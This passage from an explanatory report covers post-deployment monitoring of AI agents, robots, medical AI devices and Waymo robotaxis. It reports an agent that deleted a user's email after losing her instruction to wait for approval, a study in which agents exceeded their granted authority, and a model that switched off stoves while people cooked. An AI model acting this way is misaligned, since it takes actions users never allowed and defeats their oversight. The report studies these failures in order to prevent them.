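*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) scores agents on both the share of their questions that were useful and the share of real gaps they asked about, so asking more questions doesn't necessarily raise the score. An agent that asks ten questions and finds four of five gaps gets 40% on the first measure and 80% on the second, for a combined score of 53%. When models had to decide whether to ask, none did nearly as well as it had with complete information. Some were confident in wrong beliefs, while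 others noticed their uncertainty and still made mistakes. Training improved a smaller model's questions, and the improvement carried over to a different kind of task.

Conformal prediction offers a more formal rule for robots. *INSIGHT* (2025), a paper on robots that request help, describes an earlier system, KnowNo, which used the method to detect when a language model was unsure of a robot's next action. If more than one action passes the method's threshold, the robot asks a person to choose.

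### Permissions that software enforces

Requiring an agent to ask before acting is a safeguard only if the agent waits for the answer. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she approved. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent appears to have lost the instruction when it condensed its working memory to make room. It started deleting her email, and she had to run to her computer because she couldn't stop it from her phone.

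The unfamiliar condition was the size of the inbox, which caused the safeguard to fail. Yue's rule was part of the text the model was working with. If the email software had refused every deletion she hadn't approved, the agent could have lost the rule without doing any harm. SmarterArticles also describes a study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of test runs.

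A stricter option is a *sandbox*, a closed environment where the agent can use only certain files and tools. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. A programmer may accept that work, but many users of personal agents would avoid it by giving the agent access to everything on the first day.

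Claude Code's automatic check blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent then looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This limit is useful in unfamiliar conditions, where repeated blocks may mean that the agent has misinterpreted the task or that the check is wrong about the environment.

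A personal agent could also start each new account with narrow permissions and gain wider ones as the user confirms its work. If the user checks 60 payments and finds no mistakes, the rule of three puts the error rate in that account below 5% with 95% confidence, as long as conditions stay the same. A corrected invoice would be a new condition, so permission to pay without asking should cover only the kinds of payment the user has checked.

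### Remote help and safe stopping

A robot that doesn't know what to do can call a remote operator, who looks through its cameras and takes over or suggests a next step. This works well for occasional problems, but the maker needs enough operators. If 10,000 home robots each need four minutes of help three times a day, operators must work a total of 2,000 hours a day. If all the requests come during four hours in the evening, 500 operators have to be available at once.

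Unfamiliar conditions can also affect many homes at once. If a faulty update made 2,000 of the robots call at the same moment, the last ones would wait about 12 minutes even with all 500 operators free. The robot needs something safe to do while it waits or if the internet connection fails.

Stopping in place may be dangerous. A robot that freezes while holding a hot pan could burn a child who runs into it, and its grip may weaken. The maker has to define a *safe stopping state* for each activity and a way to reach it.

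| Situation | Risk of stopping at once | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Robot holding a hot pan | Someone walks into the pan | Put it down on a clear, heatproof surface, then stop |
| Robot halfway up the stairs | It falls if its motors switch off | Keep its balance and go back down the steps it has just used |
| Alert without fresh readings | Nurses take silence as good news | Display that there is no score and ask for a manual check |
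| Agent switching home insurance | It has cancelled the old policy but not bought a new one | Buy the new policy before cancelling the old one |

The last row shows that the order of steps can make stopping safer. A robot could similarly look for a clear surface before it picks up the pan, and leave the pan on the stove if it finds none. Finding a surface beforehand is easier than finding one after an alarm, when the detector may have given only a second or two of warning.

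Podolinsky and colleagues' detector also predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp, so that the robot can choose whether to stop, try again or hand over to a person. In one demonstration on a real robot, it warned that the gripper was about to miss a toy mushroom. The software paused the robot, moved it toward the mushroom, and let it continue successfully. The researchers did not measure how often such corrections work.

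A cautious-looking action can also be wrong in an unfamiliar home. *HomeLoop* (2026), a benchmark of simulated homes with robots and connected devices, tested the language model Gemma 4 31B on 174 combinations of home and task in ten additional homes. The model succeeded in 42.0% of these trials, compared with 60.3% for the same tasks in the main test house. It took prohibited actions in 15 of the trials in the additional homes and in none in the main house. In seven of the eight homes with a cooking task, it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking.

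A system's maker has to test its fallback actions in as many different homes as the chore itself. Turning off a stove might well be on a list of safe fallback actions, since it is sensible when nobody is in the kitchen, but the tests have to include homes where someone is at the stove, just out of the camera's view.

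## Post-market surveillance of medical devices

Some failures will first appear in use, however many homes and clinics a maker tests its product in. Makers of medical devices must by law look for such failures and report the serious ones. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the US system developed around physical products such as stents and hip implants. The system's main reporting rules date from 1995.

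AI devices rely heavily on post-market surveillance because many reach the market with little evidence about their effect on patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* attributes this lack of evidence to the usual route to market, which only requires the maker to show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one.

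### One late alert, from the ward to a recall

Suppose the FDA had cleared the deterioration alert as a medical device. (Some software that supports clinical decisions isn't legally a device, so the steps below wouldn't apply to it.) A patient at the twelve-bed clinic starts breathing faster at two in the afternoon, but the alert doesn't sound until seven.

Someone first has to recognize the failure. That may not happen, because the alert sounded, the nurses responded, and nothing on the screen showed that the program had been using the morning's breathing rate. Suppose one nurse compares the times and writes to the manufacturer.

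The maker has to record and assess her message as a complaint. Its engineers may find that the program calculated the score correctly, attribute the problem to late data entry, and close the case. More careful engineers would ask how many other customers chart on paper.

The maker then decides whether it must report the event to the FDA. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. They normally have 30 days, or five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. A maker that blames the nurses may still have to report, because user error can be a factor in a reportable event. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but they can choose whether to report malfunctions.

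The report goes into MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device problems, where analysts can look for similar reports. If they find a pattern, the maker may correct the product or withdraw it. In the US, either can count as a recall, so a software recall is often just an update. For the alert, the maker might release a version that shows "no current score" when readings are too old, and warn every clinic that charts on paper.

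Failures can go unreported at each step. If staff recognize one late alert in five and complain about half of those, and the maker judges half of the complaints reportable, the FDA receives reports of only 5% of late alerts. Twenty reports would then represent 400 late alerts.

### Identifiers, ordered studies and planned changes

A *unique device identifier* helps analysts tell which reports concern the same product. One part of the code identifies the maker and model, and another can give the serial number, the batch or, for software, the version. If several clinics reported late alerts, an analyst could use the identifier to learn that all of the alerts came from version 4.2. The code contains nothing about the site, so it wouldn't show that those clinics keep their charts on paper.

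The FDA can also demand data without waiting for complaints. Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets it order the makers of certain devices to study them after they go on sale, for example when a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. The maker of the alert might have to follow patients at 50 clinics, some of which use paper charts. Such a study would count both missed cases and patients monitored, so it could measure a failure rate. But *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025) reports that the FDA has described this authority as limited and acknowledged that it lacks the resources to expand such surveillance significantly.

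Fixing a fault can take time, because a significant change to a device may need a new FDA review. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the FDA approve certain changes in advance. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. Once the plan is approved, the maker can make those changes without another submission. A plan for the alert might allow the maker to retrain the model on new hospitals' records, as long as the model still catches at least 80% of cases in a fixed test.

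These plans suit improvements that a maker can foresee, but surveillance often uncovers problems that the maker did not expect. For example, if the maker of the alert had never considered paper charts, it could not have planned a fix for them. Only a minority of the AI devices that the FDA authorized in 2024 had a documented plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

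### Searching reports for a pattern

Analysts can't read every report closely, so they use statistics to decide where to look first. The *proportional reporting ratio* compares how large a share of the reports on one device concern a given problem with the share for other devices. Suppose a database contains these reports:

| | Missed alarms | Other problems | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| This device | 20 | 180 | 200 |
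| Other devices | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Missed alarms make up 10% of the reports on this device and 1% of the reports on the others, so

ratio = (20/200) / (100/10,000) = 10

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 16, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A common rule of thumb in drug safety is to investigate further when there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least two, and a significance test also suggests a real difference.

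The calculation leaves out exposure, the amount of use, so a ratio of 10 doesn't mean that the device misses ten times as many alarms. Suppose this device has monitored patients for a million days in total and the others for two million. It would then have 20 missed-alarm reports per million days, compared with 50 for the others, and its ratio would be high only because people rarely complain about anything else. If it had monitored patients for just 10,000 days, the ratio would still be 10, but the rate would be 2,000 per million, or 40 times that of the others.

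Unreported failures also distort the ratio. If clinics usually report one missed alarm in 100, but a news story prompts them to report one in five, the same 100 missed alarms produce 20 reports instead of one. Reports of an unrelated problem can hide a signal too. If a faulty update led to 1,800 complaints about the device's login screen, missed alarms would fall to 20 of 2,000 reports and the ratio to 1, even though the device had missed just as many alarms.

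The ratio is still a good way to choose which reports to read. An analyst could read the 20 missed-alarm reports in an afternoon and might find that most came from clinics with paper charts, if the reports included that information.

### What reports and recalls reveal about AI devices

Babic and colleagues linked 943 adverse event reports filed between 2010 and 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. All of the reports lacked the event's location, and 32% lacked its date, compared with 22% of reports for devices in general. Without the location, an analyst can't easily tell whether a device fails everywhere or only in certain clinics.

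Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 63% of the reports. The researchers caution that the makers of these two products may simply be more diligent about reporting. They also write that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, but in their table the four most-reported product types account for 82%.

The categories were also unreliable. Both reports classified as deaths involved users of the glucose monitor, but neither attributed the death to the device. In another case, a heart test wrongly cleared a patient who later had severe chest pain, and the maker traced the error to a human analyst. A platform for monitoring patients remotely would rank near the bottom by number of reports because it had only two, but both described emergency alerts that failed to reach the intended staff. This is similar to the failure at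 the twelve-bed clinic.

Recalls of AI medical devices are uncommon. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices until August 2024 and found that makers had recalled 43, or 4.8%. Half of those recalls came within 458 days of authorization. Many of the devices were fairly new, so more recalls will probably follow. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared by July 2023 and found adverse event reports for 5.2% and recalls for 5.8%. Both rates are lower than for comparable devices without AI, which may be because AI devices are safer or because their failures are harder to notice.

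Ren and colleagues also looked for warnings in MAUDE and in the safety notices that makers publish in Europe, and found none for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They may have missed some because they matched records by maker and product name, but makers probably discovered many of the faults in other ways.

Makers recalled 7.8% of the 218 devices that had no clinical performance study, compared with 2.6% of the 505 that had one. Much of this gap may reflect other differences between the devices. After adjusting for these, the researchers estimated the one-year recall risk of a typical device at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty ranges overlapped widely.

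The most common problem among recalled devices was that people had used them differently from how the maker expected, which appeared in the records of 12 devices. Software faults appeared in the records of 11. Ren and colleagues conclude that usage problems most often triggered recalls, but their data don't quite establish that, because the problem codes came from reports and notices about the devices rather than the stated reasons for the recalls. The result still fits the idea that many failures depend on the site as well as the product.

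### Where the 9% figure comes from

Dolin and colleagues, whose statistical tests for hospitals appeared earlier, write that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools include a plan for surveillance after release. They cite *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, October 2024).

That review examined the FDA's public documents on 692 devices. The documents for 9.0% of the devices contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance. Makers of the other 91% may still monitor their devices, because a surveillance plan doesn't have to include such a study and a maker can monitor a device without mentioning it in the public summary. Every maker also has to handle complaints and report serious events. But a hospital usually can't learn from these documents what monitoring to expect.

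### Errors that never become reports

Some AI errors can't be detected from a single case. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates a patient's chance of disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still be working properly, because its estimate left a 20% chance of that. But if it gives 100 patients the same estimate and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong with the device. A doctor who sees only one of those patients doesn't have enough information to report the problem.

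A University of Michigan team needed tens of thousands of patient records to show how many sepsis cases the Epic Sepsis Model missed. A nurse who treated one of the missed patients would have seen only one case of sepsis without an alert, which can happen even with a good model.

Users may also notice a problem and not report it. Babic and colleagues imagine a triage tool that doctors find useless and ignore. The doctors don't think of the tool as broken, so they have no reason to complain, and the maker has nothing to report to the FDA. A device that misses emergencies could have no reports against it for the same reason.

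The definition of a malfunction creates another gap. The alert at the twelve-bed clinic met its specification given the data it had. Whether it malfunctioned depends on what its maker promised about late readings, and engineers and nurses could reasonably disagree about that.

Babic and colleagues suggest that makers report every quarter on significant changes to a model's training data or conditions of use, and check whether similar patients get similar results. That would give the FDA some information without anyone having to complain. It would help less with changes the maker doesn't know about, such as a clinic losing its automatic monitors to a budget cut.

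Coleman and Pencina propose two kinds of check for AI devices whose outputs vary unpredictably and could harm patients. The first is to rerun the device periodically on the maker's original test data. This takes little work because the correct answers are already known, and it would reveal whether the device had changed, but not whether the clinic had. The deterioration alert would pass every time, even at a clinic that enters readings late, because the readings in the original data were prompt. The second is a shared registry that compares results across the hospitals that use a device, which would make it easier to spot a clinic whose alerts were unusually late.

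### Surveillance plans in Europe

The FDA orders studies case by case, but the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires every maker to have a surveillance plan for collecting and analyzing complaints and other evidence about its device. Makers of all but the lowest-risk devices must also write *periodic safety update reports*, at least every two years for medium-risk devices and every year for higher-risk ones.

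These reports must include sales figures, an estimate of how many people use the device and, where practicable, how often they use it. That gives regulators at least a rough measure of exposure, which a MAUDE report lacks. European makers must also report a significant increase in less serious incidents that could affect the balance of benefits and risks. If 200 alerts sounded late in three months but none led to serious harm, the maker might have to report the pattern even though it wouldn't have to report any single case.

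The rules leave much open to interpretation when the device uses AI. For example, they don't specify how to conduct clinical studies of AI devices, according to *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*.

The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, including many outside medicine. Providers must collect and analyze data on a system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. Organizations that use the system must monitor it and tell the provider about serious incidents. The act defines these as events that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The deadlines resemble those for devices:

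| Rules | Usual deadline for a report | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | 30 days | 5 working days if the maker must act to prevent substantial public harm |
| EU medical devices | 15 days | 10 days for a death, 2 days for a serious public health threat |
| EU AI Act | 15 days | 10 days for a death, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

The maker of an AI medical device can combine the monitoring plans required by the device rules and the AI Act. It reports injuries, such as one that follows a late alert, under the device rules. It reports separately under the AI Act only for breaches of fundamental rights, which could include unlawful discrimination by a triage tool.

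Under the 2024 text of the act, these duties were to start on August 2, 2026 for the high-risk uses it lists, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest. Many published summaries still give the original dates, so the current consolidated law is a more reliable source for a maker's deadline.

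### The FDA's request and the replies

In September 2025 the FDA issued a *Request For Public Comment* (2025) on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The agency noted that makers often evaluate devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict behavior in changing conditions. It asked which measurements and data sources people used, what should trigger a closer look, and how users affect performance over time. It said the request was neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy.

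More than 100 replies arrived by the December deadline, according to MedTech Dive, a trade publication. Device makers mostly opposed new rules. AdvaMed, an industry group, argued that existing quality systems already cover surveillance and that duplicate requirements could harm safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association listed makers' existing duties, including collecting feedback and handling complaints, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. The association suggested that "locked" models, which don't change by themselves after release, may not need special monitoring.

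That last argument leaves out changes in the environment. The model for deaths after heart surgery described earlier became less accurate because patients and surgery had changed, and the deterioration alert would fail at the clinic even if its code stayed the same. AdvaMed has a better case, because the existing rules already require makers to collect feedback. The FDA could specify what AI makers should collect, such as the age of readings at each site, without building a new system, but a complaint process can't detect errors that nobody recognizes.

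The American Hospital Association wanted more monitoring, with vendors responsible for it. It proposed requirements ranging from periodic revalidation to continuous surveillance, depending on risk. It also asked the FDA to add AI-specific problems to its reporting system, which has categories only for malfunctions, injuries and deaths. According to 24x7, the association pointed out that small and rural hospitals may lack the staff to monitor AI themselves, and warned against rules that would burden them. It wanted any new standards to exclude administrative tools and decision-support software that isn't legally a device.

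Hospitals and manufacturers would each prefer the other to do more of the monitoring, but neither can do it alone. A manufacturer can count alerts and measure delays, but only the hospital knows which patients deteriorated. Andrea Downing, who leads a patients' rights group, wrote that patients experience AI errors as extra visits, extra tests and confusion, effects that manufacturers rarely record.

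The FDA has since taken preliminary steps. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments on topics including post-market monitoring (FDA, 2026). It received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The paper assesses a device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be, an approach the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) broadly supported in its reply. In October the agency made it a priority to finalize its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime and to draft guidance on generative AI, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

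The most concrete step is the FDA's contract with ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, to monitor how AI devices perform in practice. ECRI (2026) announced the contract on December 3. Participating hospitals will supply more than 12 months of data for public dashboards, and recruitment will continue until March 2027, according to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026). ECRI has also started to receive reports of AI problems through its own reporting network, its chief executive said in Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

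Comparing the same device across hospitals could reveal local failures that don't appear in MAUDE. But the hospitals that take part will probably be those with good records and staff to analyze them. ECRI would need to recruit some small clinics that chart on paper. Otherwise, the dashboards could show an excellent average for the deterioration alert while it kept failing at clinics like these.

### Can this work for general-purpose agents?

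Device surveillance relies on each device having a narrow intended use, which determines what counts as a failure, and on a shared list of problems. Ren and colleagues sorted reports into 27 standard categories, including temperature, labeling and software. A personal agent has neither a narrow use nor a standard list of problems. When the agent paid the builder twice, it was following the user's standing instruction, so its maker could argue that nothing had malfunctioned.

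Almost anyone would recognize duplicate payments, deleted files, messages to the wrong person and physical injuries as harms, whatever the agent's task, and a regulator could require makers to count them. The FDA's two questions about generative AI devices would also apply to agents. An agent that can spend money without asking acts independently and can cause real losses, so it could face strict reporting rules whether it pays builders or buys groceries.

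Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, whatever people use the models for. But one duplicate invoice is unlikely to count as serious harm to property, even if the same error occurs in 10,000 households. A surveillance system for agents would need something like Europe's medical device rule on increases in minor incidents, with incidents measured per payment.

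It would work less well for harms that depend on what the user wanted. If an agent declines a wedding invitation because the calendar looks full, only the user can say whether that was a mistake, and they may not find out until after the wedding.

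## Fleet telemetry from vehicles

A self-driving car records its surroundings and its own decisions as it drives, so its maker can look for failures that nobody has reported, whereas a medical device maker usually learns of a failure from a complaint. The maker of the cars also knows how far each one has driven, so it can calculate failure rates. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, has all this data, but its cars kept illegally passing stopped school buses after the company believed it had fixed the fault.

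### From a recorded event to an update

The car's cameras, lasers and radar record the road while a computer logs what the software detected and which actions it selected. A car collects too much data to send it all, so it uses *event triggers*, which are rules that pick out moments worth keeping, such as a collision, hard braking or a request for remote help. The car uploads a clip of the moment, and people or other software label it, for instance by marking where a bus was and whether its stop arm was out. Engineers then change the code or retrain the model on the labeled clips, and test the new version on old recordings and in simulation. If it passes, the company installs it on a few vehicles and watches them before updating the rest.

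If hard braking triggers an upload 20 times per car per day, a fleet of 100,000 cars will upload 2 million clips a day. Labeling them would take 4,000 people, each working through 500 clips a day. A narrower trigger would save most of that work but miss events that nobody thought to look for.

A trigger can also share the driving software's mistakes. Suppose it saves a clip whenever the car passes a bus with its stop arm out. A car that fails to detect the arm will drive past the bus and save nothing.

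### School buses in Austin

Texas drivers must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus showing its stop signals. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software could now treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car could drive on before the bus had switched off its lights or folded its stop arm. The older feature had not caused this behavior before the release. Like the robot's fall on the stairs, the fault came from a combination, in this case of the older feature and the new software.

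Waymo's new software reached most of its fleet in mid-September. On September 22, the company's field monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued. In October, engineers investigated a rising rate of such events and identified the behavior.

Outsiders discovered the problem separately, through the media. Also on September 22, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around the front of a stopped school bus, close to children who were getting off. Media coverage of the incident led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, to open an investigation on October 17. The opening document, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one incident reported by the media and none reported by Waymo. The agency thought earlier incidents were likely because the cars were driving about 2 million miles a week.

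The Atlanta incident also prompted Austin's school district to review footage from its bus cameras. The district found 20 illegal passings since the first week of classes in August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars illegally passing school*. Waymo had the first data and found a cause, but the regulator and the district learned of the pattern from cameras that Waymo didn't control.

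Waymo installed a fix on all its cars between November 5 and 17. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reported that Waymo had assured the district in a November 5 letter that updates were in place, and that the district then counted five more violations. Some of the cars involved may still have had the old software, because the rollout only began on November 5.

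In December, Waymo formally recalled the software on 3,067 cars, all of which already had the update. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo said its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers and declined Texas officials' request to suspend service. Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026) reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January.

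At least one of the later violations had a different cause, which the National Transportation Safety Board describes in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A fix for cars that misjudge whether they are in the way can't correct a wrong answer from a person. A trigger that relied on that answer would have treated the passing as legal.

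In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman doubts that Waymo's explanation covered even the earlier cases, because many of the videos show cars that never visibly stopped or slowed. If he is right, Waymo fixed one fault and left others that led to the same violation.

### Whether the fix worked

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo said the rollout was complete.

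The fix didn't end the problem, but it may have reduced it. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete. If NHTSA's count runs to early November 2026, it includes roughly 36 school weeks after the fix. At an unchanged weekly rate, about 80% of the incidents would have come after the fix, and more given the growth in Waymo's mileage. If the true share was 60%, for example, the weekly rate fell by more than half. The total number of incidents is confidential, so outsiders can't properly calculate the change.

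Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reported that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car usually isn't cited unless someone films it.

The comparison with human drivers is also less clear than either side suggests. Koopman divides 24 violations by about 200 Waymo cars in Austin to get 12%, and estimates around 1% for human drivers. But robotaxis drive much more than private cars. NHTSA's early figures of 2 million miles a week and an estimated 2,000 cars work out to about 1,000 miles per car per week. If a private car covers 250 miles a week, the gap per mile is threefold rather than twelvefold. The number of stopped school buses each car encountered would be a better measure of exposure than miles, and Waymo could probably count them.

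Pickford, an official from the district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that "the Waymos were not learning", whereas people tend not to reoffend after a ticket. Koopman quotes Pickford's figure that about 98% of ticketed drivers did not get a second ticket that semester. This is weak evidence that people learn from tickets, because if only about 1% of drivers get a ticket in a semester, most of those who do would avoid a second one by chance. Even so, Waymo's repeated violations are more worrying than one driver's, because every car runs the same software and a successful correction should reach them all.

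### Shadow mode

Companies can test new software on real roads without letting it drive. In *shadow mode*, the new version runs in the car alongside the old one. It receives the same sensor data and makes its own decisions, which the computer records but does not carry out. Engineers then study the moments when the two versions disagreed. Silent trials in hospitals work much the same way.

Shadow mode is well suited to catching faults like the one in Waymo's August release. The old software would have waited beside a school bus while the new version would have driven on. An engineer who saw that difference would have known the new version was wrong, because the bus's stop arm was out. Since the new software can't move the car in shadow mode, a company can run it across the whole fleet and encounter many more unusual situations than in a small trial.

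Shadow mode can't show how other people would have reacted to a decision the vehicle didn't carry out. On January 12, a car behind the Waymo also passed the bus after the Waymo drove on. If the Waymo had decided to go only in shadow mode, it would have stayed where it was, and the recording would not show how the driver behind would have reacted to it moving.

The same difficulty arises whenever the two versions disagree. Suppose the new software would brake two seconds earlier to let a van merge. In the recording, the van's driver is responding to a car that hadn't braked yet. Engineers can simulate the driver's response to earlier braking, but the result then depends on how well they model the driver.

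Small errors can go unnoticed too. If the new version steers slightly too far left, the error never builds up, because the old version keeps the real car in the middle of the lane. The new version has to control some cars before anyone can see where its decisions lead.

### Why a small trial misses rare hazards

A *staged release* gives the new software to a small group of vehicles first. Real drivers and pedestrians then react to it, and a bad fault affects fewer people. If a hazard occurs r times per vehicle-day on average and N vehicles have the software, then

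expected days between events = 1/(rN)

A hazard that occurs once per million vehicle-days will turn up about every 10 days in a fleet of 100,000, but only about every 1,000 days in a trial group of 1,000.

| Hazard occurs once per | Trial group of 1,000 | Fleet of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 vehicle-days | Every day | Every 14 minutes |
| 100,000 vehicle-days | Every 100 days | Every day |
| 1 million vehicle-days | Every 1,000 days | Every 10 days |

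If events are independent, the chance of seeing at least one in t days is 1 − e^(−rNt). A two-week trial, or 14,000 vehicle-days, will almost certainly reveal the hazard in the first row, which should occur about 14 times, but has only a 1.4% chance of revealing the one in the last row. For a 95% chance of seeing that hazard, the trial group would have to drive for more than eight years, while the full fleet would need a month. The company will therefore usually discover a very rare hazard only after it has given the software to everyone.

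Waymo's whole fleet is closer in size to the trial group. With 2,895 cars, a once-per-million hazard would appear about once a year.

These times assume that the company recognizes the first event. If its trigger catches only one event in ten, the expected wait in the large fleet rises from 10 days to 100. More events also occur while engineers work on a fix. Waymo finished its November rollout 56 days after the first known school bus event, and the large fleet would have five or six more events in that time.

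A company can improve a trial by choosing its conditions carefully. A trial in July would include few school buses, no matter how many cars took part. Running it in several cities during the school year would include more of them, but the company would first have to anticipate that school buses could be a hazard.

### Five bad homes among 100,000

A hazard may also be common in a few places and absent everywhere else. Suppose 100,000 household robots each work in one home and report their failures to the manufacturer. In ordinary homes, a robot drops something about once every 1,000 days, or about 100 drops a day across the fleet. In five homes with tapering stairs, the robot drops its load every day.

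The daily total rises from 100 to 105. Chance moves that total up or down by about 10 on a typical day, so nobody looking at the fleet average would notice the change. A staged release would probably miss it too, because a random trial group of 1,000 homes has a 95% chance of including none of the five.

The maker can easily find the five homes by counting failures per home. After a week, each of them has seven drops, while an ordinary home averages 0.007. The probability that any of the 100,000 reaches three by chance is below 1%. The maker needs only a record of where each failure happened, not new sensors.

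Counting events by place would have worked less well for Waymo, because a school bus stops at many places and stays at each for only a minute or so. The company had to group events by situation instead, as its engineers did when they analyzed how often its vehicles passed buses, but a list of situations is never complete, unlike a list of addresses.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's latest results cover more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026 in five areas, including Atlanta for the first time. Waymo (2026) compared its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas over the same period, counting crashes regardless of fault. The last two columns below are calculated from the differences in crash numbers that Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*.

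| Crash category | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Implied human total | Implied Waymo total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 94% | 45 | 48 | 3 |
| Airbag deployed | 82% | 306 | 373 | 67 |
| Any reported injury | 82% | 707 | 862 | 155 |

The top row is based on about three Waymo crashes. Even if the human figure were exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction would run from about 82% to 99%, though even the low end would be a large benefit. The data can't establish much about deaths alone, because even with no deaths, the miles driven would fall short of Kalra and Paddock's threshold of 275 million.

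The result depends on the human benchmark. Waymo uses crash rates for surface streets, which suits cars that mostly drive in cities. Many minor crashes by human drivers go unreported, while a robotaxi company records nearly all of its own. Waymo (2023) acknowledged this problem after its first million driverless miles and listed other factors to account for, including road type, traffic, pedestrian density, weather and hours of operation. Only a very large error in the benchmark would reverse the result. If the true human total for injury crashes were 30% lower than Waymo's estimate, the reduction would still be about 74%.

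An earlier Waymo analysis, covering 56.7 million miles, divided crashes into 11 types and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. Quartz (2026) reported that the research was peer-reviewed and included work with the reinsurer Swiss Re. It also reported analysts' objection that the results may not apply elsewhere, because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

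An average over several cities can hide a poor result in one of them. In its September 2025 release, Waymo (2025) combined the cities by mileage and left out Atlanta and Mountain View, where it had driven too few miles for a comparison. Suppose one city accounts for 2% of the miles and has five times the injury rate of the others, with the same human benchmark everywhere. Waymo could then report an overall injury rate 82% below the benchmark, while the rate in that city was only 17% below it. Separate results for each city would show the difference, but only after the cars had driven enough miles in that city.

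Koopman's main objection is that most of the miles came from earlier software. This matters because the school bus fault appeared in a new release, after the fleet had driven 100 million miles. A single release provides little evidence about the worst crashes. Alvarez reports that Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week. If a release lasts eight weeks, it covers about 32 million miles and, at the average rates above, has about 23 injury crashes, probably including no more than one serious-injury crash. Waymo would soon notice if a release doubled the injury rate, but it could easily miss a doubling of the serious-injury rate.

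None of the school bus events covered by the recall led to a collision, so they had no effect on these comparisons. When an Austin television station asked about the buses, Waymo replied that its cars had far fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Koopman argues that a robotaxi should instead be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each situation. He wanted Waymo to exclude stopped school buses from its operating conditions until it could show that its cars met this standard.

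The average is the right figure for deciding whether robotaxis reduce injuries overall, and Waymo's evidence on that question is strong. But a good average is a poor reason to drive near school buses before a fix has been shown to work. Waymo could have avoided bus routes for a few hours on school days and kept nearly all of the overall benefit.

### The US crash-reporting order

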